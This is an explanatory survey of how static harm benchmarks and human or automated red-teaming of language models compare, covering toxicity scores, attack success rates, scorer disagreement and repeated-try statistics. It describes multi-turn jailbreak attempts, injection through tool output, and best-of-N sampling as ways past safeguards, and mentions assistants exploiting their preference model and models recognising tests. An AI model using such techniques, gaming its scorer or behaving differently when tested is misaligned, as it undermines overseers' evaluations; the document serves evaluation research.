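# Agreement between adversarial red-teaming and static benchmarks for language model harm

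## Static harm benchmarks and human red-teaming

Companies that build large language models have two main ways to measure how often the models produce harmful text, such as slurs, working instructions for a weapon, or encouragement to someone who is thinking of self-harm. A static benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts and scores the answers by the same procedure. In human red-teaming, people try to make the model produce harmful output, usually over several turns of conversation, and someone counts how often they succeed.

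Static benchmarks and human red-teaming both usually produce a percentage. Whether the two percentages measure the same thing depends on what each method counts and who does the counting.

### Prompts and scorers

The result of a static benchmark depends on its prompt set and its scorer. The scorer is the whole procedure for turning an answer into a harm score: the judge (a person, a classifier or another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful), the rubric the judge follows, the scale, and the threshold above which a score counts as harm. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps these parts separate. It has a written standard that lists the hazards and explains which answers violate it, a set of prompts, an evaluator that combines several specially trained language models (people rate a small share of the answers as a check), and a method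 for turning the results into grades. Changing any of these can change a model's grade even when the model stays the same.

The older kind of harm benchmark measures toxicity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each one in half and gave the first half to a model, which wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the text is to be toxic. Its makers define toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. The "toxicity probability" is the share of openings whose highest score is at least 0.5. GPT-3, OpenAI's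 largest model at the time, had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on openings that were not themselves toxic. This means that half of those openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, not that half of the continuations were toxic.

Harmlessness benchmarks test whether a model behaves as a decent assistant would. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic hand-wrote roughly fifty comparisons for each of four categories, including harmlessness. In each comparison, the model has to favour the better of two ready-made answers. *FinGPT* (2023), a project that produced a Finnish version of the test, notes that most tasks in the same collection have one right answer, whereas in this one either answer could count as correct. Refusing to help with violence, for example, is the "correct" choice because the test's writers believe a model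 should refuse.

Developers now more often send the model a harmful request and check whether it helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate" over prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where the system prompt adds safety guidance. The harm rate was therefore 5.33% or 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same model weights. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test, so Anthropic also tests benign prompts on the same subjects and reports over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. That share was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

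Static benchmarks can also contain attacks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) combines five benchmarks, ranging in size from 100 unsafe prompts to 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. One of the five consists of 38,961 attacks that people had earlier made on Anthropic's models. It is a fixed attack set, meaning that evaluators replay the recorded attacks unchanged on new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra likewise compares two models on difficult requests taken from ordinary use and from human red-teaming. The people who devised such attacks cannot adapt them to the new model's answers.

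### People who attack

Those 38,961 attacks come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers chose their own topics and did not know which of several models they were talking to. After each message, they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave each attempt two chances to produce a bad answer. The instructions asked for four turns, and most conversations lasted one to four. Afterward, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

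The team also trained a second model on the workers' choices between paired answers. This model scores how harmless an answer is, with lower scores for more harmful answers. They used the lowest score in a conversation as the attack's score. It tended to be lower when attackers rated their attacks as more successful, though the match was far from exact. The same conversations therefore produced two measures of success, neither of which came from a benchmark.

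A red-team result depends heavily on the attackers as well as the model, and different attackers would probably have produced a different number for the same model. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at it than others. The researchers did not know whether a worker who asked for dangerous chemistry could tell a usable answer from nonsense. Anthropic's staff, attacking informally, found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the published data. Other developers use professionals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes specialist teams, outside the group that develops the model, who look for weaknesses.

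The usual summary is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks that a judge deems successful. The judge looks at each request and answer and labels the attack a success or a failure. The rate depends on whether tries or goals are counted. Suppose a team makes ten tries at each of 100 attack goals, and 60 of the 1,000 tries succeed, reaching 40 different goals. The success rate is 6% per try and 40% per goal. Below, attack success rate means the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met within a stated number of tries.

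Software can also play the attacker, either by replaying recorded attacks or by adapting to the system it faces, as human attackers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes automated tests of both kinds. One replays a fixed set of adversarial prompts. In the other, attackers probe the model over several turns and adjust their approach. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Anthropic has a model play a user who slowly steers the conversation towards harm, following a script of aims and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts wrote. These tests fall between a benchmark and a human red team. The label "red-teaming" covers all of them, so readers also need to know who attacked, how many attempts they had and how success was scored.

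### Proxies, targets and the missing answer key

A benchmark harm rate and an attack success rate are both proxies, measured in place of the target that people want to know about. The target might be how often ordinary users meet harmful output, or whether a determined person could get real help with a crime. Each proxy can misrepresent its target in its own way. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model can correctly tell when it is in a testing environment. A model with that ability might behave better in a test than in use.

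Scoring is a deeper problem, because harm has no answer key. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, and then had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations. Their agreement on how far the attacks had succeeded was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people reviewed the same 1,050 prompts and answers. One marked 161 (15%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (10%).

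*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts annotators' disagreements into mistakes in carrying out the task, policies that leave a case open, and real differences in values, such as over whether an informational answer about sex is unsafe. Policies often leave open how to label an answer that complies with a request without endangering anybody. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether the output could cause harm, two questions that judges tend to conflate. For example, a model that answers a request for fake news with an absurd joke has arguably done what was asked without producing anything that could cause harm.

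Wan and colleagues also measured this effect by running eight scorers from the research literature on 1,040 answers that two small open models had given under one kind of attack. All eight scored 918 answers as failed attacks and 10 as successful, so they differed only on the remaining 112. Even so, the attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer. Raising the threshold on one five-point scale from 3 to 5 cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The first model appeared easier to attack under one scorer and the second under another, while the first author's own labels showed hardly any difference between them. Some of the gap came from scorer errors (one classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs), and the reference labels come from one person. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that the team reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and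 23 gave none.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators used a written rubric to judge whether answers were unsafe, without knowing which model had produced each one, and they agreed on 182 of 183. This result seems meaningful mainly as evidence about rubrics, since a stricter rubric might have produced equally good agreement on a higher rate of unsafe answers. A benchmark and a red team that follow different conventions for what counts as unsafe can therefore each be consistent and still reach different results.

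### Three senses of agreement

Agreement between two measures can mean at least three things. In an invented example, four models, A to D, have harm rates between 1% and 4% on a benchmark, and a human red team with a fixed number of tries succeeds against them between 30% and 70% of the time. The developer of model D then makes a safety change and runs both tests again.

| Model | Benchmark harm rate | Attack success rate |
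| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 30% |
| B | 2% | 45% |
| C | 3% | 50% |
| D | 4% | 70% |
| D after the safety change | 2% | 70% |

Before the change to model D, the two tests agree in rank, since both put the models in the order A, B, C, D. They disagree in level because they give different rates, and no single conversion factor would reconcile them, since the red-team rate is 30 times the benchmark rate for model A and about 17 times for model C. They also disagree in effect, because the change halves model D's benchmark rate but leaves its attack success rate the same. This could easily happen if the developer had trained the model to refuse requests worded like those in the benchmark, while the attackers used other wordings.

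The change also means that the benchmark ranking no longer matches the red-teaming ranking. Model D now ties with B on the benchmark and beats C, yet it is still the easiest of the four to attack. The perfect rank correlation across existing models did not predict this.

Judges can agree on rankings even when their scores differ. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters scored prompts for harmfulness. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Automated judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) agreed only moderately on single answers and gave different totals, but the trends across many answers were broadly the same. In both cases, the judges rated the same material. A benchmark and a red team also use different prompts, which makes agreement between them harder to achieve.

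A buyer choosing between models mainly needs to know how they rank. If the benchmark and the red team put the candidates in the same order, the buyer can use the benchmark, which is cheaper, even though its percentages are much lower. This works only while the benchmark still separates the models. Once nearly every model passes nearly every item, the benchmark is saturated and its ranking is mostly noise. OpenAI replaced its earlier standard tests with harder conversations for roughly this reason. It presents the new scores as a guide to relative performance and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

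A developer who wants to know whether a change helped needs static tests and red-teaming to agree on the change's effect, and agreement on how models rank is a poor substitute. In an early case, Ganguli and colleagues found that a safety prompt made no clear difference to red-teamers, although it had looked effective on static tests. More recently, Google DeepMind found Gemini 3.7 Flash 1.17 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated test of text safety, while the human red team reported "similar or improved" safety. The evidence of a real conflict is thin, because the model card gives no margin of error for the first result and no figure for the second. Staff who reread the flagged answers also attributed the losses overwhelmingly to false alarms or to answers that were not egregious.

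Estimating risk requires agreement in level, as does any rule with a fixed pass mark, such as Google DeepMind's launch thresholds for child safety. Agreement in level is the most demanding of the three because both rates must represent the same estimand (the exact quantity in a population that a measured rate is supposed to estimate). Even this agreement would not show how much harm a model will do. In the invented example, neither 4% nor 70% is necessarily close to the rate at which ordinary users of model D meet harmful answers. Even if both tests had produced 5%, both could have been wrong about that rate, since most users neither send lists of harmful requests nor spend their time attacking the model.

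## Safety interventions measured both ways

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic used both methods to test a safety measure, a long prompt that showed a model how a good assistant behaves. On static tests, the prompt made the company's models less toxic and better at picking harmless answers. When crowdworkers attacked models with and without the prompt, the researchers saw no difference. They suggested that the static tests had been too gentle. That may be right, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, some of which could explain the different results about as well.

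### The prompt on static tests

The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained fourteen invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Askell and colleagues introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and called it the "HHH prompt", for helpful, honest and harmless. A language model continues the text it is given, so a model given fourteen conversations with a polite and accurate assistant tends to answer the next question in the same manner. The assistant never refuses to help with something dangerous in these conversations. Two of the researchers wrote them quickly, before the tests existed, so they could not have tailored the prompt to the test items.

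The team tried the prompt on models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One test used the set of roughly fifty harmlessness comparisons. For each supplied answer *a* to a question *q*, the researchers computed log [P(*a*|*q*) / P(*a*)], which measures how much more likely the answer is given the question than without it. The model passed an item if the better answer had the higher value. Dividing by P(*a*) keeps a short or common answer from winning merely because it is likely whatever the question. Models scored higher with the prompt, and among models given the prompt, larger ones tended to beat smaller ones. Each item is worth about two percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single difference in scores.

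For the toxicity test, the team drew 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic and half not, and had each model write 25 continuations of each opening. They scored the continuations with a free classifier instead of Perspective API and took the plain average of the scores. The two classifiers' scores for the sampled openings had a correlation of 0.83. Without the prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt lowered average toxicity after non-toxic openings. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large at around 12 billion parameters.

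The results depended somewhat on the statistic. They were more erratic for expected maximum toxicity, which uses the highest of the 25 scores. On that measure, the prompt helped only the larger models after toxic openings and made the smaller ones worse. The researchers called the overall effect of prompting modest and noted that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity can lower these scores much further.

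### The same prompt under attack

Ganguli and colleagues then had crowdworkers attack models with and without the prompt. The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The team assigned workers to models at random. Most combinations of type and size received between 1,000 and 3,100 attacks, but the 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 because the team needed many conversations with one model to train the harmlessness model that later scored the attacks.

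| Model type | How it worked | Attackers' ratings of their own success | Harmlessness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | A general language model with one example conversation | The baseline | The baseline |
| Prompted | The same model with the fourteen conversations | No discernible difference from plain | Little difference from plain, and slightly worse at the largest size |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and the attacker saw the two with the best harmlessness scores | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, though tied at the largest size |
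| Reinforcement learning | Further training rewarded the prompted model for answers that scored well | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size grew, equal to rejection sampling at the largest size |

Prompted models were therefore about as easy to attack as plain ones on both measures. The red team was probably large enough to have caught a big effect. At the largest size, workers made 1,414 attacks on the plain model. Across all models they rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. If that rate applied here and every attack were independent, the difference between the plain and prompted models would carry a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A few dozen people made most of the attacks, so the true margin is wider, but an improvement of ten or fifteen points would have been hard to miss. The same workers also had no trouble detecting the effect of rejection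 sampling. (The researchers thought that those models often avoided harm by being evasive.)

Differences between attackers do not seem to explain the result either. Ganguli and colleagues' main results held when they fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline for skill. The model also adjusted for the crowdwork platform and for how harmful each planned attack was, as judged from a short description the worker wrote beforehand.

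The researchers called the result surprising and suggested that the openings in RealToxicityPrompts may be "less adversarial than the dialogue based attacks". This is plausible because a fixed opening stays the same whatever the model writes, while an attacker who gets a polite deflection can try again from another angle. In this experiment, the conversation also continued from whichever of two answers the attacker found worse. After a few turns, much of the most recent text comes from someone trying to elicit harmful answers, and the fourteen conversations at the top of the prompt may have less influence.

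The researchers suggested only as a possibility that the prompt's protection fades during a conversation. They scored every answer and could summarise a conversation by its worst score or its average. If the prompt protected the model in the first turn and then wore off, the average should have improved more than the worst score. They report that this choice made no significant difference to their results, but that finding covers the whole analysis, not the prompt specifically, so it is only weak evidence against fading. The prompt could also have failed from the first turn.

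### Other explanations for the mismatch

The two experiments used different baselines. A bare language model does not reliably keep to a conversation format, so Ganguli and colleagues gave their plain model one example conversation. The red-team experiment therefore compared fourteen examples with one, whereas the static tests had compared fourteen with none. If most of the benefit comes from the first example, perhaps because it establishes that the model is an assistant, the prompt could have a clear effect on the static tests and almost none on the red-team results without the two conflicting.

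In another test, Askell and colleagues compared a prompt containing one example conversation with the full prompt of fourteen. People chatted with two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest answer. The full prompt did somewhat better, so the other thirteen conversations evidently had some value. However, the test did not measure harm, so it does not show how much protection they added.

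The toxicity test had a more serious problem, which appears in the appendix. The plain models received only the opening of a sentence to continue. The prompted models received it inside a conversation, in which a user asked for help completing the sentence "to say something non-toxic" and the assistant agreed to provide a harmless completion. Some of the fall in toxicity could therefore come from asking for non-toxic text, and some from turning a web-page fragment into a conversation. The prompted models had neither advantage in red-teaming, because the plain models also held conversations and no attacker would ask for a harmless answer.

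Format could certainly affect these scores. The prompted models sometimes also wrote the user's next message, typically a line of thanks, and this lowered measured toxicity by more than the prompt did. The researchers noticed this and blocked it. The harmlessness comparisons are less prone to this kind of problem because the model only chooses between finished answers, but they have the same difference in baselines.

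The scorers also measured different things. A toxicity classifier detects rude or hateful language. The crowdworkers could go after any harm they liked, and they had more success asking for advice on violence than trying to elicit offensive language. They also did relatively well with what the team labelled "non violent unethical behavior", such as lying and cheating. A courteous explanation of how to cheat would get a low toxicity score but could still count as a successful attack. The fourteen conversations mostly demonstrate good manners, so they could make models more polite without making them less likely to help with something unethical. The team released the conversations, so researchers could test this by running the toxicity classifier on the answers. If the prompted models' answers were less toxic but equally harmful by the attackers' ratings, the choice of scorer would explain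 a good part of the mismatch.

Ganguli and colleagues also trained versions of their models to behave as though the prompt were present, which avoids processing it each time. This difference seems too small to matter, since in the earlier tests these versions had about the same toxicity as prompted models, and people preferred the prompted models only 53% of the time.

The static and red-team results could both be correct, because they differ in baseline and in wording. The static tests measured the effect of giving a bare model a prompt, a conversational format and, in the toxicity test, an explicit request to be non-toxic. The red team measured the effect of giving thirteen more example conversations to a model that already acts as an assistant. These differences weaken the usual reading, that real attackers showed the benchmark's safety gain to be illusory. Still, anyone who had relied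 on the static results would have expected the prompt to help against attackers, and it did not noticeably help.

### Two red-team measures that disagreed

The red team's two measures gave different results for another intervention, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training rewards the assistant for answers the preference model scores highly. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger assistants trained this way were harder to attack, as measured by the harmlessness score, but the attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

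The harmlessness score is the less independent of the two because it comes from a preference model, and these assistants were explicitly trained to score well on it. The researchers pointed out that a good result was therefore expected. The comparison between plain and prompted models does not have this problem, since neither was trained on the score.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much such training inflates the score. They split their human preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants to score well on one of the models and evaluated them with both. The scores agreed at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the preference model used in training giving the higher scores. The experiment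 covered helpfulness and harmlessness together, and it does not show that the whole improvement with size in the red-team study was illusory. It does show that an assistant can learn to exploit quirks of the preference model used to train it, raising its score on that model without a matching rise on a similar model trained separately.

The attackers' ratings also have weaknesses. Reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, and often disagreed about how far the attacks had succeeded. Leaving out the attacker's rating raised agreement on a simple yes or no, measured by Fleiss's kappa, from 0.49 to as much as 0.55, so attackers seem to have judged the attacks a little differently from reviewers. Attackers knew what they were trying to get, and may also have lowered their standards after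 several failures against a resistant model, though the experiment cannot show whether they did.

Pay may have affected the attacks too. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who made up 307 of the 324 attackers, received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused one template and changed a word or two each time. Because so few people made most of the attacks, a few such habits could affect much of the data. This noise could have hidden a modest improvement with size in the attackers' ratings. The two measures are therefore hard to rank, since training may have inflated one and noise may have made it harder to detect differences with the other.

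Bai and colleagues found similar disagreement about which of two answers was better. On about 320 examples, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team deliberately let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The instructions attackers receive also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and the same automated attacker used the resulting 45 versions to launch 22,500 attacks on five open models. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher attack success rates, and those that defined the harm with lower ones. Very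 short and very long instructions both had higher success rates than those of medium length.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers a short list of suggested topics and no definition of harm. The instructions were the same for every model, so their wording cannot explain why plain and prompted models had similar results. The wording could have raised or lowered the attack success rate for every model, and attackers with narrower instructions might have found a difference that these attackers missed. This last possibility is a guess, because Feffer and colleagues used software instead of human attackers and did not test whether instructions change the conclusion about a safety measure.

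### Training from human feedback and tests of bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback produced the opposite mismatch. People found a large improvement, but static tests showed little or none. Bai and colleagues trained some assistants only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the helpful-only assistants. They judged the others much less harmful and also very helpful.

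Static tests of social bias gave less clear results. The team used a short version of BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. Training changed the results very slightly, perhaps for the better. But even the plain models appeared almost unbiased, which the researchers took as a sign that the test measured bias poorly, so they drew no conclusion from it.

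In another test, models completed sentences about people of various races and religions, and a classifier scored how favourable the completions were. Scores rose for every group after training, so it was unclear whether the differences between groups had changed. The classifier also gave a score near zero to a calm description of an atheist who was sceptical of religious dogma and derived his values from reason and observation.

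The original gender bias test did not work well on the trained assistants. It depends on how a model completes sentences such as "The CEO was a", and the assistants were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to use a gendered word, so their few gendered completions would have given mostly noise. The researchers rewrote the sentences so that every model would use gendered words, and found that the assistants' biases closely followed those of the language models they were built on. Training had changed how the assistants treated attackers but had little effect on the associations this test measures.

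Bai and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so a test with a rigid format may offer only answers that the trained model would never give. They expected the most relevant future tests to be those in which models write freely and people interact with them. Rigid formats are a separate problem from gentle prompts, because even a very hostile test can mislead if the model would not naturally produce any of the answers it measures.

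One static result agreed with the human data. The largest preference model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, picked the better answer in 86% of the HHH comparisons, well above the plain and prompted language models. But this tested the model that did the scoring, not the assistant that people attacked.

Researchers at DeepMind reported a sharper contrast in the same year for a conversational assistant called Sparrow. They divided good behaviour into specific rules, asked human raters about each rule separately and trained Sparrow on the judgements. Participants who then tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model had broken the rules roughly three times as often (DeepMind, 2022).

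Scores on two static tests of bias got worse over the same change. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) reports that Sparrow's bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, which tests whether a model links jobs to genders when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, where the text does not contain the answer and a model that names a group anyway may be relying on a stereotype. By the overall figures, the model became much safer under adversarial attack but more biased on the benchmarks.

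Much of this conflict disappears when the two methods are compared on stereotyping alone. The 8% is an average over rules against many kinds of bad behaviour, whereas the static tests measured only stereotyping. On the rules against stereotypes and insults, Sparrow did no better under attack than the earlier model, and on the static tests it did worse. Those results still differ, but by far less than the headline figures suggest.

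The specific rules also seem to have made judging easier. Raters' agreement was 0.53 when they judged whether an answer broke a particular rule and 0.37 when they judged whether it was harmful in general. A precise question leaves people less to disagree about, though it does not remove disagreement about values.

### Later tests of prompts and training

The models in these early studies are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still add safety instructions to prompts. Two recent benchmarks, neither of which used human attackers, measured what such instructions do for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Risky-Bench* (2026) added a safety reminder to the system prompts of seven agents doing delivery tasks. The average success rate of attacks through the user's instructions fell from 20.3% to 4.6%, but attacks through tool output still succeeded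 45.3% of the time, and attacks through the agent's own code 43.4%. An evaluator who tested only user instructions would have seen the reminder remove more than three-quarters of successful attacks. The reminder also contained the benchmark's own safety rubrics, which makes the test easier, much as the request for non-toxic text did in 2021.

Results can even point in opposite directions within one benchmark. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested a safety prompt on 13 models against 20 types of attack on agents that use outside tools. With the prompt, attacks that tried to make the agent run malicious code succeeded 21.5% less often. Attacks that relied on two tools having overlapping functions succeeded 9.4% more often, and 9 of the 13 models got worse on them. Averaged over all the attacks, such a prompt could look useless even though it helped against some and hurt against others. This could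 in principle explain the flat result of 2022. However, reviewers labelled the topics of attacks only for the prompted models and those trained with reinforcement learning, so their labels cannot show whether the prompt had such mixed effects.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the original comparison. It trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize conflicting instructions by source, with the model's provider first, then the application's developer, then the user, and last any text from a tool. During training, an attacking model wrote a message to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-priority rule, then revised it based on whether it had worked, within a fixed number of tries. The final message became training material, and a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule. The attacker always worked against the current version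 of GPT-5-Mini, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved.

On twelve fixed test sets unlike the training tasks, the model resisted an average of 88.9% of the time before training and 94.8% after (an unweighted mean of the published scores). Against people who adapted their attacks to its answers, it resisted 63.8% of the time before training and 88.2% after.

Here both methods showed that the change had helped, with a larger improvement against human attackers in both absolute and relative terms. People broke the model about three times as often as the fixed tests did before training, and still more than twice as often afterwards. The fixed tests would have been a reasonable guide to whether the training worked, but they would have underestimated how often a determined person could get past it.

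This is one company's result for one model, and it concerns obedience to higher-priority instructions more than harmful text. Some of the tests measure only whether a model will reveal a password. In a separate safety test, with a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The agreement may be largely due to the kind of intervention. The 2021 prompt contained no examples of resisting an attacker, whereas this training consisted largely of attacks that adapted to the model's responses. It seems natural that the benefit would carry over to human attackers who also adapt.

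Even in this favourable case, the result depended on which static test was used. Ten of the twelve scores improved. One of the remaining two was already at 99% before the training and had almost no room to rise. The other, which tests conflicts between the provider's rules and the developer's, stayed at 86%.

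## What each number estimates and when the two can match

Human red-teamers elicited harmful responses from GPT-5-Mini two to three times as often as static benchmarks did, but both rates could be accurate because they estimate different quantities. A benchmark and a red team can be expected to match only if both accurately estimate the same quantity.

### What fixes the quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their framework from the social sciences, where researchers often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. In their account, three choices determine what an attack success rate estimates. The success criterion sets which answers count as undesirable. The goal distribution is the full population of harmful requests the evaluator cares about, which the test samples. The conditions cover how the attack proceeds, including what the attacker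 knows, how many tries are allowed and how the model is configured. The estimand is the probability that an attack on a goal drawn from that population will succeed under those conditions. The published rate estimates this probability using a limited set of prompts and a fallible judge.

They then set two requirements for concluding anything from a comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own estimand reasonably well. They illustrate the first with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. More patients survive two years than three under any treatment, so the comparison is useless even if the trial has enough patients to produce narrow confidence intervals.

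Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about comparing models and attack methods, but the framework also applies to comparing a benchmark with a red team. The two usually differ in all three components, as two of the tests described earlier do.

| | RealToxicityPrompts | Crowdworkers attacking Anthropic's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success criterion | A classifier gives a continuation a toxicity score of at least 0.5 | The attacker rates the attack as successful |
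| Goals | Sentence openings from web pages | Any harm the worker chose to pursue |
| Conditions | 25 separate continuations of a fixed opening | A conversation of up to about four turns, with two answers to choose from each time |

A gap between these two tests, such as 50% on one and 35% on the other, would not be evidence that either was faulty, and it would be a coincidence if both produced 40%.

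A test can also miss its own estimand because its prompts do not represent the intended goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that earlier researchers had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Ten concerned political activities. On a close reading of OpenAI's policy, answering one of these ten would be a clear violation, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something. The earlier researchers had reported attack success above 80% in this category for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had stressed that the company's policy explicitly prohibited such uses.

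A benchmark and a red team can match without using the same procedure, and using the same procedure does not guarantee that they match. A test of toxic speech for Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but can still measure the same concept in both. Conversely, running an identical benchmark on two versions of a model is not a fair comparison if the developer trained the second version on the benchmark's items.

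An evaluator who wanted the two rates to match could give human attackers the benchmark's own requests as goals, use one definition of success for both and fix the number of tries. The only remaining difference would be that the attackers could reword the requests. The gap between the rates would then measure how much persistence and ingenuity add to simply asking. Most published pairs of results differ in so many ways that the gap between them cannot be interpreted this way.

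None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples, which needs no estimand. One reproducible way to get a dangerous answer is enough to show that the model can give it.

### Repeated tries

Among the conditions, the number of tries is the easiest to treat mathematically, and it can produce a very large gap by itself. Suppose a model fails a given prompt with probability *p* each time, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it behaves well once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it behaves well *K* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

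1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400. The risk per answer stays at 1% however many tries are made.

Published comparisons have overlooked differences in the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival, but the new method had 392 answers per goal and the rival had one. To see how much repetition could achieve alone, they sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. An earlier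 study had tested 17 attack methods on the same model with about 50 tries each, and the best reached 88%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the 17 methods had lower success rates than repeating the plain request.

When prompts differ in difficulty, repeated tries can also change which model looks safer. In an invented example, model A has a 0.015 probability of failing on each try, whatever the prompt. Model B has a 0.20 probability of failing on each try for 10% of prompts and never fails on the rest. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model fails at least once.

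| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 53.0% | 10.0% |

Model A looks safer on one try. The two models are almost level at four tries, and by 50 tries A fails on about five times as many prompts as B, because B has already failed on every prompt it can, while A will eventually fail on any prompt. A benchmark with one answer per prompt and a red team with 50 tries per goal would correctly rank these models in opposite orders.

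The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it can give the wrong result when used with a benchmark's average failure rate. Model B's average is 2%, which would give 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, but its true rate after 50 tries is 10%. Predicting the rate after many tries requires knowing how the failures are spread over prompts, which an average does not show.

Which of the two models is safer depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular question and asks it 50 times will do much better against A. One who would accept any harmful answer might instead try 50 different prompts once each, and would succeed against A with probability 53%, as before, but against B with probability 64%, which makes B the riskier model. The 2022 crowdworkers, who could choose their own topics, were closer to the second kind of attacker, while a red team with a fixed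 list of goals is closer to the first.

Reversals of this kind also happen in real data, at least for methods of attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran automated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini using 159 harmful requests. One method was less successful than another on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. They explain this by the spread of failure probabilities across requests, which they describe with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the success rate is then approximately

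1 − *C* × *N*^(−α),

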